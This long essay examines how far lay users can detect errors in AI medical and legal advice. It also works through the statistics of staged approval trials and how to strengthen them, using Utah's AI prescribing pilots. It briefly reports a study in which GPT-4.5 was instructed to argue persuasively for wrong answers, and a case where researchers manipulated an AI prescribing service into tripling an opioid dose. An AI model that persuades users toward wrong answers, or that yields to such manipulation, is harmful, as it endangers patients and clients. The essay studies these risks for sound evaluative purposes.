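Escher and colleagues note that in the United States, complaints about the unlicensed practice of law come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials report few cases of serious harm to consumers in a year. This could mean that unlicensed advice rarely hurts anyone, or that clients seldom discover the harm.

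### What lay people notice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patients' questions and the doctors' replies from a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and on those ratings 56 per cent fell into a high-accuracy group and 44 per cent into a low-accuracy group. Then 96 lay people rated a selection of the answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each one.

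| Answers | Share rated valid | Trust (1–5) | Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

The differences between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers could be due to chance, so a satisfaction survey would not have exposed the low-accuracy group.

However, some of those answers may have been more accurate than their label, because an answer could be put in the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians marked it "maybe". Three of the four physicians also rated the doctors' replies, knowing which answers came from the AI, and they rated the AI much more harshly. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. Some of the doctors' replies were also hasty posts full of typing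 errors, which probably lowered their ratings.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test by Zada and colleagues in which experts and non-experts judged 94 answers that ChatGPT-4.0 gave to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. The two groups agreed on only 34 per cent of the answers.

Lay people also like AI's legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT-4o and to specialist lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. With the source hidden, 50 people gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82.

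These differences are small, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was accurate, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake. But one of their examples shows how a client could miss an error. A homeowner wrote that the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that colour and material matter only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. If the lawyer was right and no special case applied, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice would give up a fence she was entitled to build and have no reason to think the advice was bad.

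People might still learn to distrust a bad adviser over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on psychology students. Each student answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

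In one experiment, 128 students never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 per cent of them, and the AI that had been right four times persuaded 90 per cent. The students felt unsure about the fifth question, so many might have changed their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues expected about 40 per cent to switch by chance.

A later experiment made the test harder by choosing a fifth question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The AI now had to talk the student out of the right answer. It succeeded this often with the students who had conversations:

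| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback quickly became wary of the bad adviser, but they were also more easily convinced by the good adviser's one wrong answer because of its record. For students who got no feedback, the previous errors made no significant difference. Students tended to rely heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Most patients and clients are like the students who got no feedback.

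The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary bad advice, because the AI was allowed to lie and told to be as persuasive as possible. The students also had nothing at stake and weren't allowed to look anything up. The models in all these experiments are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the experiments give no reason to think users would find the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

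Omissions seem especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for errors in a model's explanations of its verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, they missed the error and still trusted or agreed with the model in 35 per cent of cases for omissions, compared with 14 per cent for contradictions and 12 per cent for invented material. The experiment didn't test medical or legal advice, but omissions are common in both. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. The chatbots averaged 80 per cent accuracy but overlooked significant clinical information in every case.

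Escher and colleagues found the same weakness in legal advice from current chatbots. They turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal practice into test conversations and ran them on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Their automatic classifier labelled 58 per cent of the responses as work the courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models did more of this work and referred users to lawyers less often.

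Four lawyers then read 40 of the conversations. They were more worried about questions the chatbots never asked than about invented cases. In immigration matters, the chatbots collected too few facts and then presented a confusing set of options, some of which could make a migrant more visible to the officials trying to deport him. The migrant could notice that a question was missing only if he already knew why it mattered.

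### Do labels and warnings help?

A company could tell users which level of automation produced their advice. No experiment seems to have tested exactly this, but researchers have tested labels that name the source.

Shekar and colleagues showed 100 people answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall, but the "doctor" label raised trust in the AI's high-accuracy answers. A label that implies a doctor's involvement may therefore reassure people more than it informs them.

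Schneiders and colleagues found that ChatGPT lost its lead over lawyers when participants knew who had written each answer, because the lawyers' average was higher among those participants (7.30, against 6.74 in the group that didn't know). ChatGPT's average was also slightly higher in the group that knew, at 7.42. Knowing the source apparently made people more comfortable with lawyers without making them warier of AI.

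General warnings don't seem to work much better. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but the adviser still persuaded most of those who got no feedback on questions they were unsure about. The notice under a chatbot's answer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it may make people more careful in general, but it can't help them tell a good answer from a bad one.

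A warning attached to a particular answer could help more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) surveys experiments with several kinds of warning, including uncertain wording and a note that the system has no data on the question. Such a warning is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Omissions are the hardest errors to flag this way, because a system that never asked about the patient's kidneys may have no sign that anything is missing.

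Texas law nevertheless gives disclaimers considerable weight. In 1999 a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and other documents, was practising law. Escher and colleagues report that the state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

If a company discloses the level, a plain description would probably work better than a number or a category. Even the applicants and reviewers who worked with the American Medical Association's categories confused them, so patients are unlikely to tell them apart. The new name for level 2 driving is a better model because it makes clear that drivers must keep supervising.

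If the woman were told "No doctor has read this prescription", she would at least know that she might want to ask one. Sampling review needs to be described with particular care, because a programme in which doctors read one prescription in twenty can truthfully advertise that "doctors review our prescriptions", and many patients would take this to mean that a doctor had read theirs.

### What a client's approval can catch

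Garfield.Law's clients approve each step, which protects their choice. The plumber may prefer losing his £900 to threatening a customer who sends him regular work. But when he approves a step, he can catch an error only if he is able to recognise it.

Some evidence suggests that people are better at telling when advice is wrong if they already know something about the subject. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the opening conversations covered questions the students felt confident about. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the final questions, where the students felt unsure, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

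The plumber's memory of when he finished the job is probably firmer than a student's intuition about physics. So a company can make approval more useful by showing clients the facts separately from the conclusions. Before a renewal, the woman could see and correct a short list of the facts the system is using: her other medicines, the date of her last blood test, and a statement that no doctor has told her to stop the tablets. The list wouldn't help with a fact the system had left out, and her approval of the conclusion below it would add very little.

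### When the alternative is no advice

Most of this evidence compares AI with a professional or with the correct answer, but many people would otherwise get neither. Utah's legal sandbox already measures risk against the help people can currently get.

Whether AI advice is better than none depends on what people would have done without it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. If real emergencies resembled the test cases and everyone followed the advice, about 48 of every 100 people with an emergency would seek care quickly enough. The chatbot would help if only 30 would have done so without it, but would do serious harm if 70 would have.

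These figures are disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure to how such tests pose their questions. This is a weaker claim than the one in the title of an earlier version, which attributed the failure to the format and "not model capability".

In the United Kingdom, the realistic alternative to an AI model may be NHS 111 online, the health service's own symptom checker. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both AI models classified all five simulated emergencies correctly, while NHS 111 underestimated one. NHS 111 made no mistakes on the five milder cases, but the AI sometimes recommended emergency assessment unnecessarily. Ten cases are far too few to rank the three, and no patients took part.

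Patients also have to find the advice in the reply. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a dizzy user first needed to answer a clarifying question, but ChatGPT-5.5 put that question at the end of its reply, after relevant medical information.

More people are already going to court without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that from 2005 to 2022 the share of American federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent. By 2025 the number of such cases was 62 per cent higher than in 2019, and the increase was greatest in suits that require a lot of drafting. This is consistent with chatbots helping people to file, but it doesn't show whether they win.

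Escher and colleagues say it is unclear whether people are better off with chatbots than with no help. They cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. That could be because the documents are bad, or because people with weak cases, which no lawyer would take, are more likely to use AI.

A regulator that approves a tool because it is better than no help also needs to find out how many of its users would otherwise have had none. Over the same six years, the number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3 per cent, or roughly 6,000, while the number with a self-represented party rose by about 16,000. If the total number of disputes would otherwise have stayed the same, up to four in ten of the additional self-represented cases could involve people who would once have hired a lawyer. For these people, the right comparison is still a lawyer.

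## How much can a trial stage prove when errors are rare or hidden?

A trial stage of a few hundred cases can show that a system is not often wrong. It can't show that serious errors are rare enough to ignore, because a trial of that size will often contain none even if the system makes them occasionally. The evidence is even weaker when reviewers miss errors, and some kinds of error would stay hidden no matter how many cases they read.

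### What no errors in 250 cases means

Suppose a system makes an error in a share p of its cases, and a reviewer catches a share s of those errors. The reviewer then catches an error in a share ps of all cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a catch is (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Utah's first stage has 250 cases. If the system were wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer (s = 1) would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.988²⁵⁰) of finding no errors in that many cases. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after 250 clean cases is therefore 1.2 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be below 5 per cent. After 1,000 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.3 per cent.

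Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their series of keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It also applies to drug trials. Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that a reaction not seen in any of 100 patients could still affect up to 3 per cent of those who take the drug later.

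The same limit applies to legal work. A lawyer who checks fifty contract summaries and finds no mistakes can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is no higher than 5.8 per cent. If she stops checking with 500 similar contracts left, up to 29 of those summaries could be wrong.

All these bounds hold only if the reviewer catches every error. A clean record limits only the rate of *caught* errors, ps, so if the reviewer catches half of the errors, the bound on the system's error rate doubles, to about 2.4 per cent after 250 cases and 0.6 per cent after 1,000. The table shows how often a trial would end with no caught errors.

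| True error rate | 250 cases, perfect reviewer | 250 cases, reviewer catches half | 1,000 cases, perfect reviewer | 1,000 cases, reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 29% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 88% | 37% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 99% | 90% | 95% |

If a system makes a serious error in one of every 100 cases (top row), reviewers will probably detect the problem in the first stage and almost certainly in the second. Rarer errors are harder to detect. If the rate is one in 1,000 (middle row), a perfect reviewer has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no serious errors in the first 250 cases, and a reviewer who catches half of them has an 88 per cent chance. For a system ten times safer, those chances are 98 and 99 per cent, so a clean first stage does very little to distinguish the two systems.

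### The first catch under sampling review

Sampling review finds such an error much more slowly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 requests a month, and a doctor reads 10 per cent of them afterwards and catches half of the serious errors in those cases. If one case in 1,000 contains a serious error, the system makes about one a month. The doctor has a one in twenty chance (0.1 × 0.5) of reading that case and noticing the error, so the first catch takes about 20 months on average. By then, about 19 other patients have received a wrong prescription that no reviewer noticed.

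The wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. There is a 55 per cent chance that the doctor will catch no errors in a year, the length of Utah's agreements. If the doctor read only 5 per cent of cases, the lowest share Doctronic's agreement allows, the average wait would be 40 months.

Doctronic's numbers are smaller than those in this example. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026, or about 257 a month. Its figures were obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests. Even if it had renewed all 2,317, catching the first error at that pace would take about six and a half years.

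Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told a board meeting in March that he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). He was speaking about a pilot in which a doctor still approved every prescription renewal. The arithmetic supports his fear more strongly at the sampling stage, when a patient could easily be hospitalized by a kind of mistake that no reviewer had yet come across.

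### How an unsafe system can score 99 per cent

Concordance mostly measures how the system does on easy cases, so it doesn't avoid the problem of rare events, even though every case adds to it. If 1 per cent of renewal requests should be refused, a system that approves everything agrees with a perfect doctor 99 per cent of the time, despite approving every request it should have refused.

A cautious system might receive the same 1,000 requests, ten of which should be refused. It sends all ten to a doctor, along with 40 that turn out to be fine. It makes no dangerous mistake but agrees with the doctor in only 960 cases, or 96 per cent. The system that lets ten unsafe prescriptions through scores three percentage points higher on a simple count of agreement.

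If unsafe requests are rare, a program that approves everything could pass Legion Health's gates. The gates require more than 98 per cent agreement with reviewers in 250 requests, then more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000. If agreement is measured across all requests, 1 per cent of them are unsafe, and the reviewers make no mistakes, the program would pass the first gate 89 per cent of the time, because it passes whenever four or fewer of the 250 requests are unsafe. It would pass the second 46 per cent of the time, and both about 41 per cent of the time.

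If the reviewers noticed only half of the unsafe requests, the program would pass both gates about 96 per cent of the time, so worse reviewing makes the gates easier to pass. Legion's real system is very different from this program because it has hard stops. These provide the protection, and the percentages add little.

A regulator can reduce the problem by counting approvals and refusals separately. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly agreement rates for each, which let the state publish 91 per cent for renewals and 69 per cent for escalations. The office wrote in its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was not rushing to reduce it. That is the right attitude, but a company facing a single combined threshold would have a reason to make its system escalate less.

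If the count covers only the renewals that the system recommends, the cautious system scores 100 per cent and the careless one still scores 99. This ranks them correctly, but a gap of one percentage point is hard to detect in a small trial. A system whose true agreement rate is 97 per cent would pass Legion's first gate by luck about 13 per cent of the time. One whose true rate is 98.5 per cent should pass, but would fail about a third of the time.

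Agreement also depends on what people compare. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video or telephone consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of them and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent, which means 95 disagreements on diagnosis but only four on treatment. Both figures could be correct, because several infections call for the same rest and fluids. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

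### Five hard stops are too few

Nolla Health's gate partly addresses this problem by also forbidding missed hard stops, but a trial may contain very few cases that should trigger a hard stop.

Suppose that five of Nolla's first 100 patients are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise unsuitable for the treatment, and that the system stops all five. A system that misses 45 per cent of such patients would still stop all five about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The rule of three would give 60 per cent instead of 45, but it is accurate only for more than about 30 cases. A system that misses one in five, an unacceptable rate, would stop all five about a third of the time.

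A system would have to stop 59 unsuitable patients in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in twenty. If five in every 100 patients are unsuitable, it would take nearly 1,200 patients to find 59. Nolla's first two stages cover 500 patients, according to HealthDay.

The five patients might also be similar. If all of them were teenagers who entered their real date of birth, the system passed by calculating their ages, and the trial gave no evidence about how it handles pregnancy. A patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant would not be counted, since neither the system nor the doctor would have a reason to stop.

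The same difficulty arises with individual drugs. If a drug makes up 4 per cent of a group's 250 renewals, doctors see it only ten times, and ten renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent. August AI's list has about 148 drugs and starts with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. If renewals were spread evenly across the list, 1,000 of them would include about seven for each drug.

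In practice, related drugs share many rules, so evidence about one blood pressure tablet is partly evidence about another. How far to pool the evidence is a medical judgement that the formula can't supply. Starting with the safer drugs is sensible for patients, but the early record then comes from the cases least likely to contain a serious error.

### Errors that more cases would not reveal

Reviewing more cases doesn't help when we don't know how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose doctors review 10,000 renewals and catch five serious errors. If they catch every error, the system makes one serious error in 2,000 cases. If they catch only a tenth, it makes one in 200. Reviewing another 100,000 cases would give a more precise rate of caught errors but still wouldn't show which of these error rates is right.

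When reviewers see the system's answer before forming their own, automation bias can raise concordance. Suppose doctors would agree with the system 85 per cent of the time if they worked independently, but go along with its draft in half of all cases. Measured agreement is then 50 per cent plus half of 85 per cent, or 92.5 per cent. Deference has removed half of the disagreements, including any of those that would have exposed a serious error. The regulator sees higher concordance and fewer errors, just as it would if the system had improved.

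Doctronic paid its own doctors to review its first-stage renewals, and the company also rated the risk in each disagreement. This can affect the result even if everyone is honest. Many objections are borderline, so a doctor who leans slightly towards approval will raise fewer objections and make them seem less serious.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the state is now checking the company's figures through ten volunteer clinicians, who are not official auditors. Independent clinicians can correct for a commercial bias, but if they read the same file as the company's doctors, they will also lack any facts missing from it.

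**The system and the reviewer miss the same errors.** If the reviewer cannot see an error, s is zero and the chance of a clean record is 100 per cent, however many cases are reviewed. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, note that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, which both need blood tests for safe use.

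The reviewing doctors sometimes noticed that a test result was missing and asked for it. They can spot such a gap when they know what should be in the file. But if a patient forgets to mention that a specialist changed her treatment last month, her file looks complete to them.

A second reviewer helps only with errors that are visible in the file, so would not help in the case of the forgotten specialist. Two doctors who each independently catch half of the visible errors would together catch three quarters. If a serious visible error occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of catching none in the first 250 cases is 88 per cent with one doctor and 83 per cent with two.

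**Harm can appear after the trial ends.** Doctronic's contract with the state requires it to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware" and to send a final report within 30 days of the contract's end. A renewal can last 90 days, so a patient who gets one in the last week could still be taking the tablets two months after the final report. If errors were spread evenly over the year and each took six months to show, only about seven in twelve would be visible by the final report. For the harm to be reported, someone would also have to connect the illness with the renewal and tell the company.

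The lack of harm during prior review is also weak evidence because a doctor had to approve each renewal at that stage. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company claims 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but also that reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they make up more than 2 per cent. The doctors' objections should have kept these prescriptions from the pharmacy.

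When doctors review the system's advice before it reaches patients, a record of no adverse events reflects the system and its reviewers together. The better the reviewers are at catching errors, the less that record shows about the next stage, where their approval is no longer required. If the system errs in a share p of cases and doctors catch a share s of those errors, errors reach patients in a share p(1 − s) of cases under prior review and a share p without it. If doctors had been catching nine errors in ten, the number reaching patients would rise tenfold when required approval ended, even though the system was no worse.

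Updates to the system also weaken the evidence from earlier cases. Suppose no errors are found in 250 cases, 50 from each of five successive versions. The last version's 50 cases alone are consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for all 250. Rewording one question probably leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but replacing the underlying model may leave very little.

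The formula also assumes that errors occur at random, but software errors often don't. If a program is wrong about how two drugs interact, it will be wrong for every patient who takes both. A trial that includes no such patient can't reveal the fault, which will then repeat in every clinic that uses the program. Once somebody finds the fault, however, the company can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with a habit shared by a thousand doctors.

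### Is this standard too strict?

Defenders of staged trials can object that the severity of errors matters more than their number. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. An error rate of 1.2 per cent would be tolerable for these creams but not for blood thinners. Early in Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of the disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

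This is a good argument for letting the acne pilot move faster, but it is much less reassuring for drugs that can kill. The most severe errors are usually the rarest, so a small trial is least likely to detect them. Twenty harmless disagreements about missing test results don't show how often the system would renew a drug that causes internal bleeding. They might give some warning if the same weakness, such as failing to ask about tests, caused both the disagreements and the dangerous renewals, so it helps to sort disagreements by cause as well as severity.

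Another objection is that a 95 per cent bound is a worst case, and decisions should rest on the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know before the trial, and that cautious bounds can backfire when people put them into later calculations. "It is better to be candid than conservative," the paper concludes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises comparisons between a best estimate for one option and a worst case for another. Suppose a large audit finds that doctors make a certain error in 0.3 per cent of renewals, while a new system has made none in 250. The rule of three puts the system's upper bound at 1.2 per cent, so it could be four times worse than the doctors, but it may well be safer.

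Both papers are right about this, and a regulator who refused every system whose upper bound on serious errors exceeded the doctors' average would refuse nearly all new systems. But prior knowledge doesn't make the trial more informative. If a regulator's earlier evidence is equivalent to two serious errors in 2,000 cases, or one in 1,000, adding 250 cases without a serious error changes the estimate to two in 2,250, or one in 1,125. The regulator may have good grounds for confidence, but nearly all of them predate the first stage. The earlier evidence therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the stage itself, particularly if it came from the company or from a different task.

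The strictness also looks unfair compared with ordinary practice, where a new doctor can sign renewals alone without anyone first reviewing 250 of hers. Conventional renewals often rest on little information too, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its memorandum on medical records. If ordinary renewals are careless, a system could make serious errors and still be an improvement on them.

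Nobody can tell whether Doctronic's system makes more errors than doctors without measuring errors in ordinary renewals too. If doctors made a serious error in one renewal in 1,000 and the system made two, a study would need about 23,500 renewals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 257 requests a month, Doctronic would take more than seven years to supply its group. A study of more common, less serious errors could be much smaller, and might be the most anyone can realistically expect.

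The comparison also leaves out what happens after an ordinary renewal. Smith told the Associated Press, in remarks quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. A doctor who renews a prescription carelessly may correct the mistake at the patient's next appointment. If the ease of automated renewal leads the patient to skip that appointment, the system needs to be right more often than the doctor did.

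The best defence of staged trials is probably that the first stage doesn't have to prove everything, because later stages keep collecting data. Under the original terms, doctors would have reviewed 1,250 patients' renewals by the end of Doctronic's second stage. Counting one renewal per patient, reviewers who catch every error would have a 71 per cent chance of catching at least one error of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and reviewers who catch half would have a 46 per cent chance. Retrospective review can also prevent some harm. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the second-stage review must take place soon after the prescription goes out. A doctor who reviews it the next day can still telephone a patient who has taken one wrong tablet.

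The sampling stage adds evidence slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, reviewers who catch every serious error would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding one. Reviewers who catch half would need about 6,000. At 100 sampled cases a month, that would take two and a half years for the first group and five for the second, provided the company doesn't replace the model in the meantime.

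Doctronic's contract calls for a language model to check every patient interaction for quality and safety, whatever share the doctors sample. This could reveal serious errors sooner. At 1,000 cases a month, an automated reviewer that caught only 30 per cent of them would find the first one in a little over three months, compared with 20 months for the doctor who reads a tenth of the cases. But the reviewer works from the same conversation, and if the company builds it on the same model that approved the renewals, it may miss the mistakes that model made.

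## What would make a stage harder to pass by mistake?

Planted errors are probably the most useful addition to a stage, because they show what share of errors the reviewers catch, which a regulator can't learn from ordinary cases. Other remedies deal with missing facts, delayed harm and companies that grade their own products. All of them take money or time, and several that work in hospitals are hard to copy in law.

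### Running silently beside normal practice

In a silent trial, an AI system works on real cases as they arrive, but the professionals handling those cases don't see its answers. Evaluators later compare its answers with the professionals' own. Automation bias can't inflate the agreement between them, because the professionals have no AI answers to defer to, and a bad system doesn't affect anyone's care.

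*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a swelling in an infant's kidney comes from an obstruction. On the data its developers first used, the model had a 90 per cent chance of ranking an obstructed case above an unobstructed one. On new patients this fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the figure was between 85 and 91 per cent in two more silent datasets.

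British hospitals have used the method too. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the software first ran in "shadow mode", with its output hidden from radiologists, and the results helped to configure it and prepare its safety documents. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials, so hospitals can mean quite different things by the term. The leader of a project writing guidance would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

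Silent running works best for software that reads an existing scan or record. Silent running of Doctronic's system would require patients to answer its questions and then get their renewal from a doctor who hadn't seen the answers. This is inconvenient for patients, but it would show which facts the doctor found and the system missed, which a review of the system's own file cannot do.

A debt recovery firm could run a system silently on claims its solicitors are already handling. It could also use closed files, whose results it knows, though these contain only the facts a solicitor thought worth collecting. In both cases the firm may need its clients' consent before it enters their papers into the system.

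### Deciding before seeing the answer

Once a tool is in use, a reviewer can still record her own decision before seeing the tool's draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, citing Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial decisions in criminal cases. Participants received a case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number.

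The medical evidence at first looks less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who decided first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 percentage points higher. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, which could also be due to chance.

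However, the AI in this trial scored 87 per cent by itself, so doctors usually gained by following it. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. The doctor's first answer is useful for a gate even if she then changes it, because the programme can calculate concordance from the first answers and treat patients according to the final ones.

The software must also record its final answer before it receives the doctor's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that what the doctor had written influenced its analysis.

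The tool saves no time on those cases, because the doctor does the whole job herself. A programme could limit this to a random fifth of cases. For the rest, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

### Planted errors

An evaluator can also mix drafts with known errors in with the real ones and count how many of the flawed drafts the reviewers stop. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist, where a hospital can state that its overseers know about automation bias and have a stop button. Only a test shows whether the overseers detect wrong outputs.

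Suppose evaluators plant 60 wrong renewals and the doctors stop 30. The doctors' catch rate is about 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of roughly 37 to 63. If the same doctors have found five serious errors in 10,000 real renewals, the true number is probably about ten, or between 8 and 14 allowing only for the margin on the catch rate. Without the planted cases, the evaluators would not know the catch rate and could not tell whether the real renewals contained five serious errors or fifty.

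*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to build test cases. An evaluator works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and changes one thing in another copy. Anyone who misses the error has therefore missed that specific change. The method comes from a chemistry example, and according to the paper, using it in patient care would require clinical cases and clinical judges.

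Sixty extra drafts add little work for reviewers who already check thousands. The programme must keep planted prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy, and reviewers should know that tests occur but not which drafts are tests. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may become unusually alert, which would inflate the catch rate. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

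Evaluators can test the system with invented patients. A small trial may include only five people who should trigger a hard stop, but evaluators can write 60 such cases in a few days. Some of the invented patients can forget to mention a specialist's advice, which would show whether anyone in the programme could have found out about it. Evaluators can also try to trick the system. In March 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company shouldn't see the test cases in advance, since it could adjust its product to pass them.

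Planted cases suit law particularly well because an invented file contains no client's confidential information and the evaluator knows the right answer without waiting for a court to rule.

### Reading the risky cases

When doctors read only a sample of cases, they can concentrate on those most likely to contain a serious error. If a doctor instead reads a random 100 of the 1,000 renewals each month and catches half of the errors she reads, she needs 20 months on average to find an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

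Suppose 100 of the renewals are for blood thinners or for patients whose other medicines have recently changed, and these account for 60% of the serious errors. If the doctor reads 80 of these 100 and 20 of the other 900, the average wait to find a serious error falls to about four months for the same amount of reading. But if all the serious errors are in the other 900, the wait rises to 90 months. The programme therefore needs to include some randomly chosen renewals to check whether it has correctly identified the risky ones.

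Utah's newer pilots already require doctors to read every case with a reported harm or a clinician's objection, though this catches only problems that someone has noticed. In debt work, the risky cases include defended claims, claims close to a time limit and claims against a debtor whose legal name is uncertain. Garfield's planned "risk-based sampling" sounds similar, but its founder has not said which documents it would check more often.

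### Outcomes and outside evaluators

To detect errors that the file doesn't show, someone has to find out what happened to the patient. *AI as an intervention* argues that evaluations should measure patients' outcomes, but acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive. A cheaper option is to measure an earlier event linked to the outcome, such as whether patients on blood pressure tablets had the kidney tests that were due.

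Health records make such follow-up possible, but few companies seem to publish the results. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists published post-release evidence for the eye-screening product IDx-DR but none for two others, Eyeart and RetCAD. Patients who use an AI service may also differ from those who see a doctor, so comparing the two groups' hospital visits without adjusting for those differences would mislead.

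Outcomes are harder to use in law. Parties often settle in private, and a debtor who never responds has not tested the claim. If the system wrongly tells a client not to sue, there is no court record of the mistake. When a case does lead to a judgment, it takes months.

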